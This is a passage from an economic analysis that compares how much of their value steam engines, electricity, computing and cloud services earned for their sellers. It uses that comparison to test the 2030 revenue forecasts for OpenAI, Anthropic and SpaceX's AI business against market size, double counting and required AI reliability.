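Steam engines took much longer to matter. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water power in Britain until 1830. Early engines burned too much coal to compete with water in most places, and half of all steam power in 1870 was still in mining and cotton. Stationary engines, which drove pumps and mills, added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in 1760–1800 and 0.14 points in 1870–1910. Including railways, steam's contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year in 1850–70, about 80 years after Watt's engine.

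Steam engine makers' sales were tiny compared with railway receipts. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) puts the output of new steam power at about 0.3% of GDP in 1830–60. Its figures for cost and horsepower imply that by 1910 users spent about 1.9% of GDP on their engines, but that included coal, labour and interest as well as the machines.

Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a third of the value of the coal that their engine saved compared with an older one. That share, before their costs, is far more than Nordhaus's 2.2%. But the patent expired in 1800, when Britain had only about 35,000 steam horsepower. By 1907 it had 9.7 million, so the patent covered very little of the eventual use.

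The cost of steam power fell by about seven-eighths between 1760 and 1910. The capture rate in 1910 was about 0.12 when measured against the engines of 1760 and about 0.5 when measured against those of 1870. Revenue here means the user's whole bill, so the engine makers' own rate was lower. The choice of comparison also matters for AI, because a model that costs a tenth as much as a person may cost nearly as much as last year's model.

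### Electricity

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) is the best-known account of why a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but US manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. Factories had been built around a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left everything else in place. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners lay out their factories to suit the flow of work.

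According to Crafts's 2001 paper, electricity companies' sales were about 0.9% of US output in the early twentieth century, and electrical machinery makers' sales were about 0.8%. The combined 1.7% includes some double counting because power companies bought machinery. Electricity added about 0.56 percentage points a year to growth in 1899–1929 and 0.98 points in 1919–29. About 0.7 of those 0.98 points came from factories' gains from reorganising.

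Over ten years, those gains would have raised output by about 7%. Taking that as the saving and 1.7% as the revenue gives a capture rate of about 0.2. This estimate is rougher than those for railways because factory owners also had to supply new buildings, training and ideas. Electricity companies earned competitive profits, so most of the benefit went to factories and then, through competition and higher wages, to customers and workers.

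### Computing

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts's 2003 paper on steam cites later estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that information and communications technology (ICT) added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of US output per hour in 1974–90 and 1.79 points in 1996–2001. Crafts argues that the real puzzle is why economists expected more so soon, since ICT's contribution in 1974–90 was already larger than steam's had ever been. Part of the gap between ICT and steam exists because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which nobody has done for steam engines.

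Sellers' revenue can grow rapidly even as prices fall. Computing became about 50% cheaper each year between 1950 and 2005, but customers bought so much more of it that the sector making ICT products grew from 1.4% of US business output in 1974–90 to 2.5% in 1996–2001.

The capture rate for computing depends heavily on the starting date. Prices have fallen so far since 1950 that valuing modern computing at the 1950 price would give a figure far larger than the world economy. A more useful estimate adds up the yearly gains from cheaper production of ICT between 1974 and 2001, which came to about 11% of output. Revenue was 2.5% of output, so the capture rate was about 0.2.

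David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013) that information technology still raised productivity after 2004, but by less than in the preceding decade.

Cloud computing, in which firms rent computers over the internet, is the closest precedent for how labs sell AI. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (2018), by Byrne, Carol Corrado and Sichel, found that Amazon's cloud prices fell faster after 2014, as Microsoft and Google competed harder. Yet Amazon's annual report for 2024 shows cloud sales of about $108 billion and operating profit of about $40 billion, so a few large sellers can keep high margins while their prices fall. We can't calculate what share of the cloud's value Amazon kept, because there is no settled estimate of how much the cloud has raised productivity.

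### Revenue and impact compared

In the table, an asterisk marks arithmetic based on the published figures. The other revenue and growth figures come from Crafts's papers.

| Technology | Sellers' revenue as a share of output | Contribution to yearly growth in output per worker or hour | Lag before the largest effect | Who gained most | Approximate capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, Britain | 6.0% (1870–1910) | 0.26 points (1850–70) | 20 to 40 years from the first major line in 1830* | Passengers and freight customers | Passengers: 0.08–0.13 in 1865*, at most 0.3 in 1912*. Freight: at most 0.5 in 1865* |
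| Stationary steam engines, Britain | 0.3%, new engines only (1830–60) | 0.14 points (1870–1910) | About 80 years for steam as a whole | Mines, mills and their customers | 0.12 against 1760 engines*, 0.5 against 1870 engines* |
| Electricity, US | 1.7%* (1899–1929) | 0.98 points (1919–29) | About 40 years | Factories, their workers and customers | 0.2* |
| ICT, US | 2.5% of business output (1996–2001) | 1.79 points* (1996–2001) | About 25 years from the first microprocessor in 1971* | Buyers of ICT and their customers | 0.2* |
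| Cloud computing, Amazon only | About 0.1% of world output (2024)* | No settled estimate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The electricity figure covers growth in total output, while the ICT figures leave out the gains users made by reorganising, which Oliner and Sichel did not estimate. If those gains were as large as they were for electricity, the capture rate for ICT would be well below 0.2.

British railway receipts rose from 4.0% of GDP in 1850–70 to 6.0% in 1870–1910, but the railways' contribution to productivity growth fell from 0.26 percentage points a year to 0.07. By the later period the network was mostly complete. Travellers still benefited from it every year, but those benefits grew more slowly.

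Economists disagree about whether computing raised productivity unusually quickly. Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, found a long lag before steam, electricity and ICT each raised productivity growth. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, call ICT the notable exception to the usual delay. The length of the lag depends heavily on whether it is measured from the first computers, the microprocessor or the personal computer. Crafts (2010) estimates that ICT had raised productivity by 2006 about as much as steam did in 150 years, and suggests that societies have become better at using new technologies.

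### How similar is AI?

A vendor whose product replaces workers has an unusually clear reference price, which is what the customer already pays them. If a firm knows what its customer-service staff cost, the vendor can offer to do the same work for half as much. Boulton and Watt could charge so much because mine owners could measure the coal they saved. An AI that fits into an existing job may also need less reorganisation than electric motors did, which would let the vendor ask for more of the saving. A model also uses computing power each time it works, which helps keep its price up, whereas ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy.

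But a wage only sets the most a customer will pay. The actual price depends on the customer's next-best option, which may be another company's model. Watt's patent kept competitors away for decades, whereas AI labs already face rivals with similar models and cheap open-weight alternatives. Most firms will also have to check AI's work and change how they operate, so they will want to keep part of the saving to cover those costs.

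Even a lab with no competitors might choose a low price. If demand is as responsive to price as Foreman-Peck found for rail travel, cutting the price to an eighth increases sales 15-fold, which multiplies revenue by about 1.9. If demand for programming or legal advice is that responsive, a lab that wants to maximise revenue should charge far less than a programmer or lawyer does, as long as its costs are low enough.

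The historical cases support a capture rate of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 for AI in 2030, though this range is a judgement from a handful of cases, not a statistical interval. The high end fits work where customers have a cheap alternative to AI or where running the model is costly, and the low end fits work where AI is much cheaper than people and several vendors compete. Rates between 0.1 and 0.3 seem more likely than higher ones, because most of the long-run comparisons fall in that range and AI prices are dropping quickly.

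In the $935 billion example, this range implies that AI does between 4.7% and 23% of the world's knowledge work. The 23% figure is probably too high even if the capture rate is 0.1, because much of the revenue would come from new demand, as it did with train journeys.

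## What do the labs' targets add up to?

The examples so far count only OpenAI and Anthropic. Their rivals hope to sell AI to many of the same customers, so each target could look achievable on its own even if the total exceeds what customers will spend.

### SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on SpaceX's share offering that June, expected the company's AI revenue to grow from $3.2 billion in 2025 to $34.5 billion in 2027 and $322 billion in 2030, according to CNA's *Goldman Sachs expects SpaceX's AI revenue to surge 100-fold by 2030*. It expected satellite internet and rockets to bring total revenue to $474 billion. Other analysts' forecasts of total revenue were lower. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Predicts SpaceX Revenue Could Hit $1 Trillion by 2030* gives $330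 billion from Morgan Stanley and $195 billion to $400 billion from others.

Musk has named much larger figures. On an October earnings call, he said SpaceX could finish 2027 with a run rate of up to $1 trillion (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Could Exit 2027 with Up to $1 Trillion*). On 6 November, he gave that figure a 2% chance and called $500 billion his "best guess", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Wants To Turn AI Compute Into A $500B Business Next Year*.

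SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.6 billion, or about $58 billion a year. Musk thought 70% growth was possible in each of the next two quarters, which would raise the annual rate to about $170 billion. Revenue would then have to triple over the last three quarters of 2027 to reach his best guess.

SpaceX's AI division earned $7.6 billion in the third quarter, almost half of what Goldman had forecast for all of 2026. But most of this came from renting computing capacity to other AI developers, and CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* compares the business to a cloud provider's. Világgazdaság's *A határ szó szerint a csillagos ég* (2026), a Hungarian report on Goldman's forecast, says SpaceX leased a whole data centre to Anthropic because Grok had too few customers to fill it.

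### Google, Microsoft and the rest

Google and Microsoft sell their own AI products and also rent computers to other labs and ordinary businesses. Google Cloud's revenue, which includes office software and AI chips, doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (ABC Color, *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses*, 2026). Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% to $33.2 billion (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, 2026). If both grew by 25% a year until 2030, an arbitrary rate well below their recent ones, their combined revenue would reach about $620 billion a year.

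The totals below leave out Meta, which uses AI largely to sell more advertising, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, so they underestimate the whole industry's revenue.

The table separates company targets, outside forecasts and executives' remarks. The SpaceX target comes from its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Envisions SpaceX Revenue To Hit $3.5 Trillion*. A dash means the calculations here use no figure of that kind.

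| Company | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Company target | Bank or analyst forecast for 2030 | Executive's remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $350 billion in 2030 | — | — |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | $190–200 billion in 2028 | $685 billion (Goldman), $505 billion (New Street) | — |
| SpaceX, AI only | $7.6 billion | — | $322 billion (Goldman) | — |
| SpaceX, whole company | $14.6 billion | $100 billion run rate in December 2026 | $474 billion (Goldman), $330 billion (Morgan Stanley) | $500 billion run rate in December 2027, about $1 trillion of revenue in 2030 (Musk) |
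| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | — | — | — |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | — | — | — |

OpenAI's target and Goldman's two forecasts add up to $1,357 billion in 2030. Including $620 billion for Google Cloud and Azure would raise the total to almost $2 trillion.

The 2028 total is rougher because only Anthropic has a figure for that year. If OpenAI grew steadily from its 2027 target to its 2030 target, its 2028 revenue would be about $157 billion. The same method gives $73 billion for SpaceX's AI division, which would bring the total for the three companies to about $425 billion.

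### Counting the same money twice

These totals are larger than what end customers would spend, because AI companies buy from one another. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a research application. The application's owner pays Anthropic $40 for the model, and Anthropic pays SpaceX $20 for computing. The three sellers together report $160 of revenue, but the law firm has spent only $100.

Labs' payments to their suppliers are already a large part of this market. According to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, SpaceX said in a filing that 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue came from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That would be about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI division's revenue. Google reportedly pays SpaceX another $920 million a month, even though it also sells computing to Anthropic.

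OpenAI and Microsoft are a more extreme case. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI's total revenue that quarter was also $10 billion. Adding the two companies' sales therefore double-counts an amount equal to OpenAI's entire revenue. Microsoft did not say how much was for cloud services and how much was its share of OpenAI's sales, reportedly 20%.

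Revenue totals also depend on how labs report marketplace sales. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through another company's cloud and the cloud keeps a hypothetical $15, Anthropic can report $100 (gross) or $85 (net). Under gross reporting, the $100 purchase adds $115 to the two companies' combined revenue. If clouds still supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in 2030 and kept the same 15%, the choice between gross and net would change Goldman's $685 billion by about $49 billion.

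Some spending on the labs' models never appears in their revenue. Microsoft no longer shares its income from selling OpenAI's models, so customers who buy them from Microsoft add nothing to OpenAI's revenue (Peterson 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*).

A corrected total should count only money from outside the group of labs. For the high end, we assume that all of SpaceX's $322 billion comes from outside customers, so the total stays at $1,357 billion. For the low end, we use New Street's forecast for Anthropic and assume that two-thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue still comes from other labs. That leaves $107 billion for SpaceX and $962 billion in total. For 2028, removing two-thirds of SpaceX's share lowers the total from $425 billion to about $377 billion.

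The corrected range for 2030 is therefore about $1.0 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Google's and Microsoft's sales of their own AI would add to this, but most of what they earn from renting computers to OpenAI and Anthropic would not.

Double counting may also reconcile Goldman's forecasts for SpaceX and Anthropic. Világgazdaság writes that the SpaceX forecast requires Grok to overtake Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in areas such as programming and chatbots. Five months later, Goldman's analysts forecast that Anthropic would earn more than twice as much as SpaceX's AI division in 2030. Both forecasts could be right if SpaceX earned much of its money by renting computing to Anthropic, which the analysts expect to spend nearly $400 billion on computing that year. But most of SpaceX's $322 billion would then be money that customers had already paid to Anthropic.

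### Where the money would come from

The corrected range is about 0.8% to 1.2% of world GDP in 2025, which was $118 trillion. This comparison is only a guide to scale because GDP counts value added, which excludes what a company pays its suppliers. The range also exceeds the combined annual revenue of Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent), which is about $880 billion at their third-quarter pace.

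The world spends about $3 trillion a year on software and IT services and a little over $1 trillion on advertising. Three AI companies would need revenue equal to between a third and almost half of all software and IT services spending, or roughly all advertising spending.

Some of that money would come out of these markets. Suppose the three companies earned $1.2 trillion. If $600 billion of that replaced a fifth of today's spending on software and IT services, and $150 billion came from search and other advertising, the remaining $450 billion would have to come from employers' wage bills or from new spending. If AI replaced only a tenth of spending on software and IT services, the remainder would be $750 billion.

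A given amount of AI revenue requires much more automation if it displaces wages than if it displaces software spending. At a capture rate of 0.3, earning $450 billion by displacing wages would mean automating work that would have paid people $1.5 trillion. If the revenue came from new spending, customers would have to fund it from higher income or by cutting other spending.

The line between AI and software spending will also blur. If a software company adds a model to its product and raises the price, part of the increase goes to a lab. The increase looks like growth in the software market, even though the software company may keep little of it.

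### How much revenue AI investment needs

The consultancy Bain estimated how much the AI industry must earn to justify its spending on data centres. It expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031 and assumes that capital spending can be a quarter of the industry's revenue. That implies revenue of $6 trillion a year, as Rai reported in *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres* in September 2026.

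The answer depends heavily on the assumption that capital spending is a quarter of revenue, a ratio Bain calls ambitious but reasonable, according to InfoCom's *Η Bain εκτιμά ότι οι υποδομές AI απαιτούν αγορά σχεδόν 6 τρισ* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, capital spending was 40% of revenue at Alphabet and 49% at Microsoft. At those ratios, $1.5 trillion of investment would need only $3.1 trillion to $3.8 trillion of revenue. But Alphabet spent $9 billion more cash than it received in those three months, so companies probably can't keep investing at that rate indefinitely.

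Bain expects existing kinds of AI product to supply much less than $6 trillion. ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself* gives the breakdown for 2031:

| Source of revenue | Bain's estimate |
|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | $200–400 billion |
| Business use, such as programming, sales and customer service | $1–1.4 trillion |
| Further search and advertising revenue | $100–200 billion |
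| Self-driving vehicles, drones and other autonomous machines | $400 billion |
| Robotics and simulation in industry | $900 billion |
| New products, such as drugs and materials | $2.7 trillion |

The first two rows total $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion. The last row is the least secure because Bain calculates it by subtracting everything else from $6 trillion, which shows how much is missing but isn't evidence that customers will buy that much.

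Bain also says that paying for the infrastructure would require AI to add about one percentage point a year to world economic growth. Over five years, that would add roughly $6 trillion to a $118 trillion economy, about as much as AI sellers would need to earn. Unless much of their revenue replaced existing spending, little of the gain would be left for anyone else.

A calculation based on investors' returns gives a lower figure. Bain expects companies to spend $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion on data centres by 2030. To recover $5 trillion with a 10% annual return, owners would need about $810 billion a year after running costs if the equipment lasted ten years, or $1.3 trillion if it lasted five. If running costs took half of revenue, customers would have to pay $1.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion a year. This calculation covers only what companies build by 2030, whereas Bain's $6 trillion would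 fund continued spending of $1.5 trillion a year.

Peterson calculated how much annual revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need after ten years to justify their valuations, which were $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. If investors want a 15% annual return and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as spare cash, the two need a combined $2.79 trillion a year. If investors want 10% and the companies keep 40%, they need $733 billion. About three-quarters of the value in the first case comes from cash that arrives after the tenth year.

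Even the demanding case doesn't require the companies to reach the 2030 figures. Peterson assumes steady growth, which puts their combined revenue at about $305 billion after four years, less than a third of the sum of OpenAI's target and Goldman's forecast for Anthropic. An investor could pay those prices and still expect both companies to miss the 2030 figures by a wide margin, as long as they kept growing quickly until 2036. At the valuations investors were discussing in the autumn, $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, the revenue required after ten years rises to $5.4 trillion in the demanding case and $1.4 trillion in the easier one.

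### The market shares implied

Bain's estimates also give three possible sizes for the AI market in 2031: $1.2 trillion, $1.8 trillion and $6 trillion. Using them for 2030 gives the labs an extra year of market growth. The table shows what share each company would need.

| Revenue in 2030 | Small market: $1.2 trillion | Middle market: $1.8 trillion | Large market: $6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own target: $350 billion | 29% | 19% | 6% |
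| Anthropic, Goldman: $685 billion | 57% | 38% | 11% |
| SpaceX's AI division, Goldman: $322 billion | 27% | 18% | 5% |
| All three, high end: $1,357 billion | 113% | 75% | 23% |
| All three, low end: $962 billion | 80% | 53% | 16% |

In the middle market, OpenAI's and SpaceX's shares look reasonable, and Anthropic's is high but possible for a market leader. But together the three shares leave only a quarter of the market for Google, Microsoft, Meta, every Chinese developer and every company that sells cheap access to open-weight models. Google alone could plausibly want that much, since its Gemini app has a billion users. In the small market, the three high-end figures can't all be right.

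Musk's target of $1 trillion in SpaceX revenue for 2030 makes the problem worse. Subtracting Goldman's forecasts for satellite internet and rockets leaves about $850 billion for AI. Adding OpenAI's target and Goldman's figure for Anthropic brings the total to almost $1.9 trillion. That is more than the whole middle market, unless a large part of SpaceX's revenue comes from the other two companies and is therefore counted twice.

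Forecasts like these can be inconsistent even when everyone is honest. An analyst who covers one company can reasonably assume that it will take customers from its rivals, while an analyst who covers a rival assumes the reverse. Each forecast describes a future in which that company does well, and those futures can't all happen together.

If other companies took 40% of the market, the whole market would have to reach $1.6 trillion to $2.3 trillion for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to earn the revenue in the corrected range. The lower figure is within Bain's estimate for existing kinds of AI product. To reach the higher figure, the market would also need about $500 billion from products that barely exist yet, such as industrial robots and AI-designed drugs, or for AI to do much more office work than Bain expects.

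## What would AI have to do by 2030 to earn this much?

How capable AI must become to earn this much depends on what the labs sell. Advertising and cheap subscriptions could supply about half of OpenAI's revenue in 2030 without much improvement in its models. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads and relies mostly on business customers, so its models would have to do far more work.

### OpenAI's revenue by product

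The most detailed public breakdown of OpenAI's projected 2030 revenue comes from The Information and dates from February 2026, when the company was forecasting about $284 billion. Two outlets that relay it give slightly different numbers. Both give $150 billion from consumers, including advertising. Salis, writing for Aigazine, gives $78 billion from business versions of ChatGPT, $40 billion from selling other companies access to OpenAI's models, and $16 billion from new products such as hardware. The Decoder gives $70 billion, $47.5 billion and $15 billion for those three categories.

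Salis is the less reliable source, because the article gives OpenAI's 2023 revenue as $18 billion when it was about $1 billion. But the disagreement hardly matters, because business products and model access total $118 billion in one version and $117.5 billion in the other. The two versions probably just classify about $8 billion of sales differently.

The table shows how the forecast has changed. Only the last row is current, and CNA's report of that presentation doesn't split the total by product.

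| Date of forecast | Total for 2030 | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, superseded | $174 billion | For 2029 only: ChatGPT subscriptions $50 billion, agents $29 billion, free users and new products $25 billion, model access $22 billion |
| September 2025, superseded | $200 billion | ChatGPT $90 billion, free users and new products $60 billion, agents $25 billion, model access $25 billion |
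| February 2026, superseded | $284 billion | Consumers $150 billion, business products $78 billion, model access $40 billion, new products $16 billion |
| September 2026 | $350 billion | Not public |

If the February proportions still held, business products and model access would bring in about $145 billion of the $350 billion.

### Advertising and subscriptions

Two-thirds of the consumer revenue is advertising. OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). The Information gives almost the same figures, with $102 billion in 2030, but says revenue forecasts that far out are hard to take seriously.

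The plan assumes weekly users will triple to 2.75 billion. Each user would then bring in about $36 a year, up from less than $3 in 2026. OpenAI's 2025 projections were more cautious, with each free user bringing in $15 in 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025).

None of this requires a model that can work alone for hours. Axios points out that people often tell a chatbot exactly what they want, which is valuable information for advertisers. OpenAI mainly needs more people to spend more time with ChatGPT. But average daily use fell by 18.3% between early March and mid-May 2026, to 20.6 minutes, according to Apptopia data in Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress*.

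Ad revenue of $100 billion would be about a tenth of what the world now spends on advertising. Google alone sells more than $80 billion of ads a quarter, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. The brokerage New Street thinks OpenAI's ad revenue could pass $100 billion in less than four years, a forecast that MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) calls "remarkably bullish".

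OpenAI has probably missed its ad target for 2026. Its ads were earning about $3 billion a year by late 2026, but even if they had earned at that rate from the start of April, they would have brought in only $2.25 billion by the end of December.

Subscriptions and other consumer sales would have to supply the remaining $50 billion. Subscriptions alone would require about 520 million subscribers at $8 a month, or 208 million at $20. OpenAI had just over 50 million subscribers in early 2026, about 6% of its weekly users. With 2.75 billion users, it would need 19% of them to pay $8 a month or 8% to pay $20.

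OpenAI expects to gain subscribers mainly through a cheaper plan. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reports that at the start of 2026 the company forecast 122 million consumer subscribers for the year, mostly on an $8 plan with ads. Allmind, summarising The Information's reporting, says OpenAI expected 112 million people on that plan and expected the number on the $20 plan to fall by 80%, to about 9 million. At US prices, this mix would bring in about $13 billion a year in subscriptions, compared with almost $11 billion from the roughly 45 million people previously on the $20 plan. Most of the growth in consumer revenue would therefore have to come from ads.

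### OpenAI's forecast for agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on its own, such as researching a market and building a financial model. In early 2025, OpenAI expected to earn $3 billion from agents that year and $29 billion in 2029, nearly a quarter of its revenue. It reportedly planned to charge between $2,000 and $20,000 a month per agent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*. Earning $29 billion a year would take about 1.2 million agents at the lowest price or 120,000 at the highest. The Japanese investment company SoftBank planned to spend $3 billion a year on these products, as much as OpenAI expected to earn from them in 2025.

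Demand for agents was much weaker than OpenAI had hoped. Around its launch in mid-2025, ChatGPT Agent had four million weekly paying users, about 11% of all paying users, but that number fell below one million within a few months. The Information reports that people didn't quite know what to do with it. OpenAI halved its 2025 revenue forecast for agents to $1.4 billion. It also cut $26 billion from its longer-term agent projections, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks*.

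These cuts don't necessarily mean that OpenAI had lost faith in autonomous work, because it was considering building agents into ChatGPT instead of selling them separately, which would move their revenue to a different line. In the same revision, OpenAI raised its six-year forecast for ChatGPT by $70 billion and lowered its 2029 forecast for agents only from about $29 billion to $25 billion. The February 2026 breakdown has no separate line for agents.

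The episode does show that a model may be able to do a task without many people paying for it. The agents of 2025 were also much less capable than today's, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem came from the product and how much from the lack of an obvious use.

### Anthropic's business customers

Goldman forecasts that businesses will supply $586 billion of the 2030 revenue, Stanciuc reported. If the remaining $100 billion or so comes mostly from individuals and Claude stays free of ads, reaching that amount would take about 417 million subscribers at $20 a month. That is eight times as many as OpenAI had in early 2026, so even this smaller part of the forecast is ambitious.

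Goldman expects Anthropic's total revenue to be about $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029. Hospodářské noviny's *Snový nárůst tržeb, ale kladná bilance až v roce 2030* (2026), a Czech report based on the Financial Times, says the bank's representatives gave these figures orally to a potential investor. If revenue grew at a constant rate from 2027 to 2029, it would be about $245 billion in 2028, a quarter above the midpoint of Anthropic's own range.

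Anthropic has beaten its own forecasts before. In late 2025 it forecast revenue of $15.2 billion for 2026 and $38.9 billion for 2027, according to The Decoder. Its 2026 revenue is on course to exceed both figures.

Most of this growth comes from customers spending more each year. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers who had spent $100 one year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over twelve months. At $10 million each, Anthropic would need 58,600 customers to earn $586 billion. Its five largest customers spent an average of about $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, it would need about 265 customers.

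Coding is one of the main uses of Claude, but it can't produce $586 billion alone without a huge increase in demand for software. If the world has 30 million professional programmers who cost their employers an average of $60,000 a year (round numbers chosen for illustration), the total wage bill is $1.8 trillion. At a capture rate of 0.3, AI vendors would earn a combined $540 billion if AI did all of this work. If AI did half of it and Anthropic had half the market, Anthropic would earn $135 billion, about as much as Goldman expects from the whole company in 2027.

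The other $451 billion would have to come from other kinds of work, or from software that nobody would have paid programmers to write. *Anthropic prepara una salida a bolsa millonaria* (iProUP, 2026) reports that Goldman's forecast also depends on drug discovery, legal and accounting analysis, and industrial automation. At a capture rate of 0.3, $451 billion corresponds to about $1.5 trillion of human work. That is about 4% of the $40 trillion that Anthropic claims for knowledge work, but Claude would have to be useful in many more professions.

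### Customers times price

The same $586 billion could come from very different products. The table compares three monthly prices, two of them from OpenAI's 2025 plans for agents. It assumes that each professional using the AI costs their employer $100,000 a year and that the capture rate is 0.3.

| Price per user per month | Users needed for $586 billion | Human work the AI must do for each user |
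|---|---|---|
| $200 | 244 million | 8% of one job, or about three hours a week |
| $2,000 | 24 million | 80% of one job |
| $20,000 | 2.4 million | Eight whole jobs |

At a capture rate of 0.1, the AI would have to do three times as much for each user.

Every row represents the same total amount of work, equal to about 19.5 million full-time jobs at $100,000, but the rows require different kinds of AI. An assistant can save a lawyer three hours a week by doing short tasks that she checks as she goes. A $20,000 agent has to do the work of a small department, and customers will not pay that much if they must hire several people to supervise it.

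The next table adds OpenAI's business revenue and shows how the total would grow. It assumes that businesses supply 40% of OpenAI's revenue and 86% of Anthropic's. The first figure came from OpenAI's finance chief in early 2026, according to The Daily Upside, and the second is from Goldman's forecast for 2030. OpenAI's share was probably higher by the autumn. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's statement that its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter. The 2028 row uses the midpoint of Anthropic's own range and the earlier estimate of $157 billion for OpenAI.

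| Period | Business revenue, both labs | Users needed at $200 a month | Users needed at $2,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026, run rates | $89 billion | 37 million | 3.7 million |
| 2027 | $158 billion | 66 million | 6.6 million |
| 2028 | $230 billion | 96 million | 9.6 million |
| 2030 | $726 billion | 303 million | 30 million |

More than three-quarters of the increase comes after 2028, so the labs could meet their 2027 and 2028 targets and still be far from the kind of business Goldman expects in 2030.

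### How reliable the work must be

A firm that gives a task to an AI pays for the model, for someone's time to explain the task and check the result, and for a person to redo the work when the AI fails. As a fraction of what a person would cost, the total is:

**cost = c + v + (1 − q)**

Here c is the capture rate, v is the time spent instructing and checking the AI as a fraction of the time a person would need for the whole task, and q is the chance that the AI succeeds. If c is 0.3 and v is 0.2, an AI that succeeds half the time costs the firm as much as a person, and one that succeeds 80% of the time costs 30% less.

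Using AI for longer tasks saves a firm a larger share of the task's cost if checking time doesn't grow in proportion. Suppose instructions and checking together take half an hour, whatever the task's length. At 80% reliability and a capture rate of 0.3, the firm breaks even on one-hour tasks and saves 37.5% on four-hour tasks.

A $20,000 agent has to meet a much higher standard. If one person oversees eight jobs' worth of work, checking and redoing can take at most an eighth of the time people would have needed to do the work themselves. At 80% reliability, redoing failed work alone takes a fifth of that time, so the agent falls short however long the tasks are. At 90% reliability, the tasks must be about 20 hours long, and at 95%, about seven hours.

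These figures are generous to AI because they leave out failures that the supervisor misses and any cost of a failure beyond doing the work again. A false citation in a court filing or a wrong number in a company's accounts can cost far more than that. Errors are easier to catch in programming, where automated tests find many of them.

### Milestones for 2027, 2028 and 2030

The milestones below are estimates based on this arithmetic. They assume that businesses spend more mainly because they give AI longer tasks. If growth came mostly from new users of cheap assistants, less capable AI would be enough to meet the revenue targets.

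| By the end of | Task length and reliability | Kinds of work | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 hours at 80% in programming, 1 hour at 80% elsewhere | Mostly programming, with some law, finance and research | A person checks every result |
| 2028 | 8 hours at 80% in programming, 4 hours at 80% elsewhere | Routine work in law, finance and research as well | One person oversees three or four jobs' worth of work |
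| 2030 | 8 hours at 95%, or 20 hours at 90% | Most office work | One person oversees about eight jobs' worth of work |

AI may already have passed the 2027 milestone for programming. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It calls this the model's time horizon. In METR's May 2026 table, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Horizons at 80% are several times shorter. If this model's 80% horizon was a tenth to a fifth as long, it was at least 1.6 to 3.2 hours.

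The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that pace, it would have reached about 6 to 13 hours by December 2026 and would reach 50 to 100 hours by the end of 2027. If it doubled every six and a half months, close to METR's average since 2019, it would still reach about 15 to 30 hours by then. On either trend, the length of software tasks that AI can complete is unlikely to hold the labs back in 2027 or 2028.

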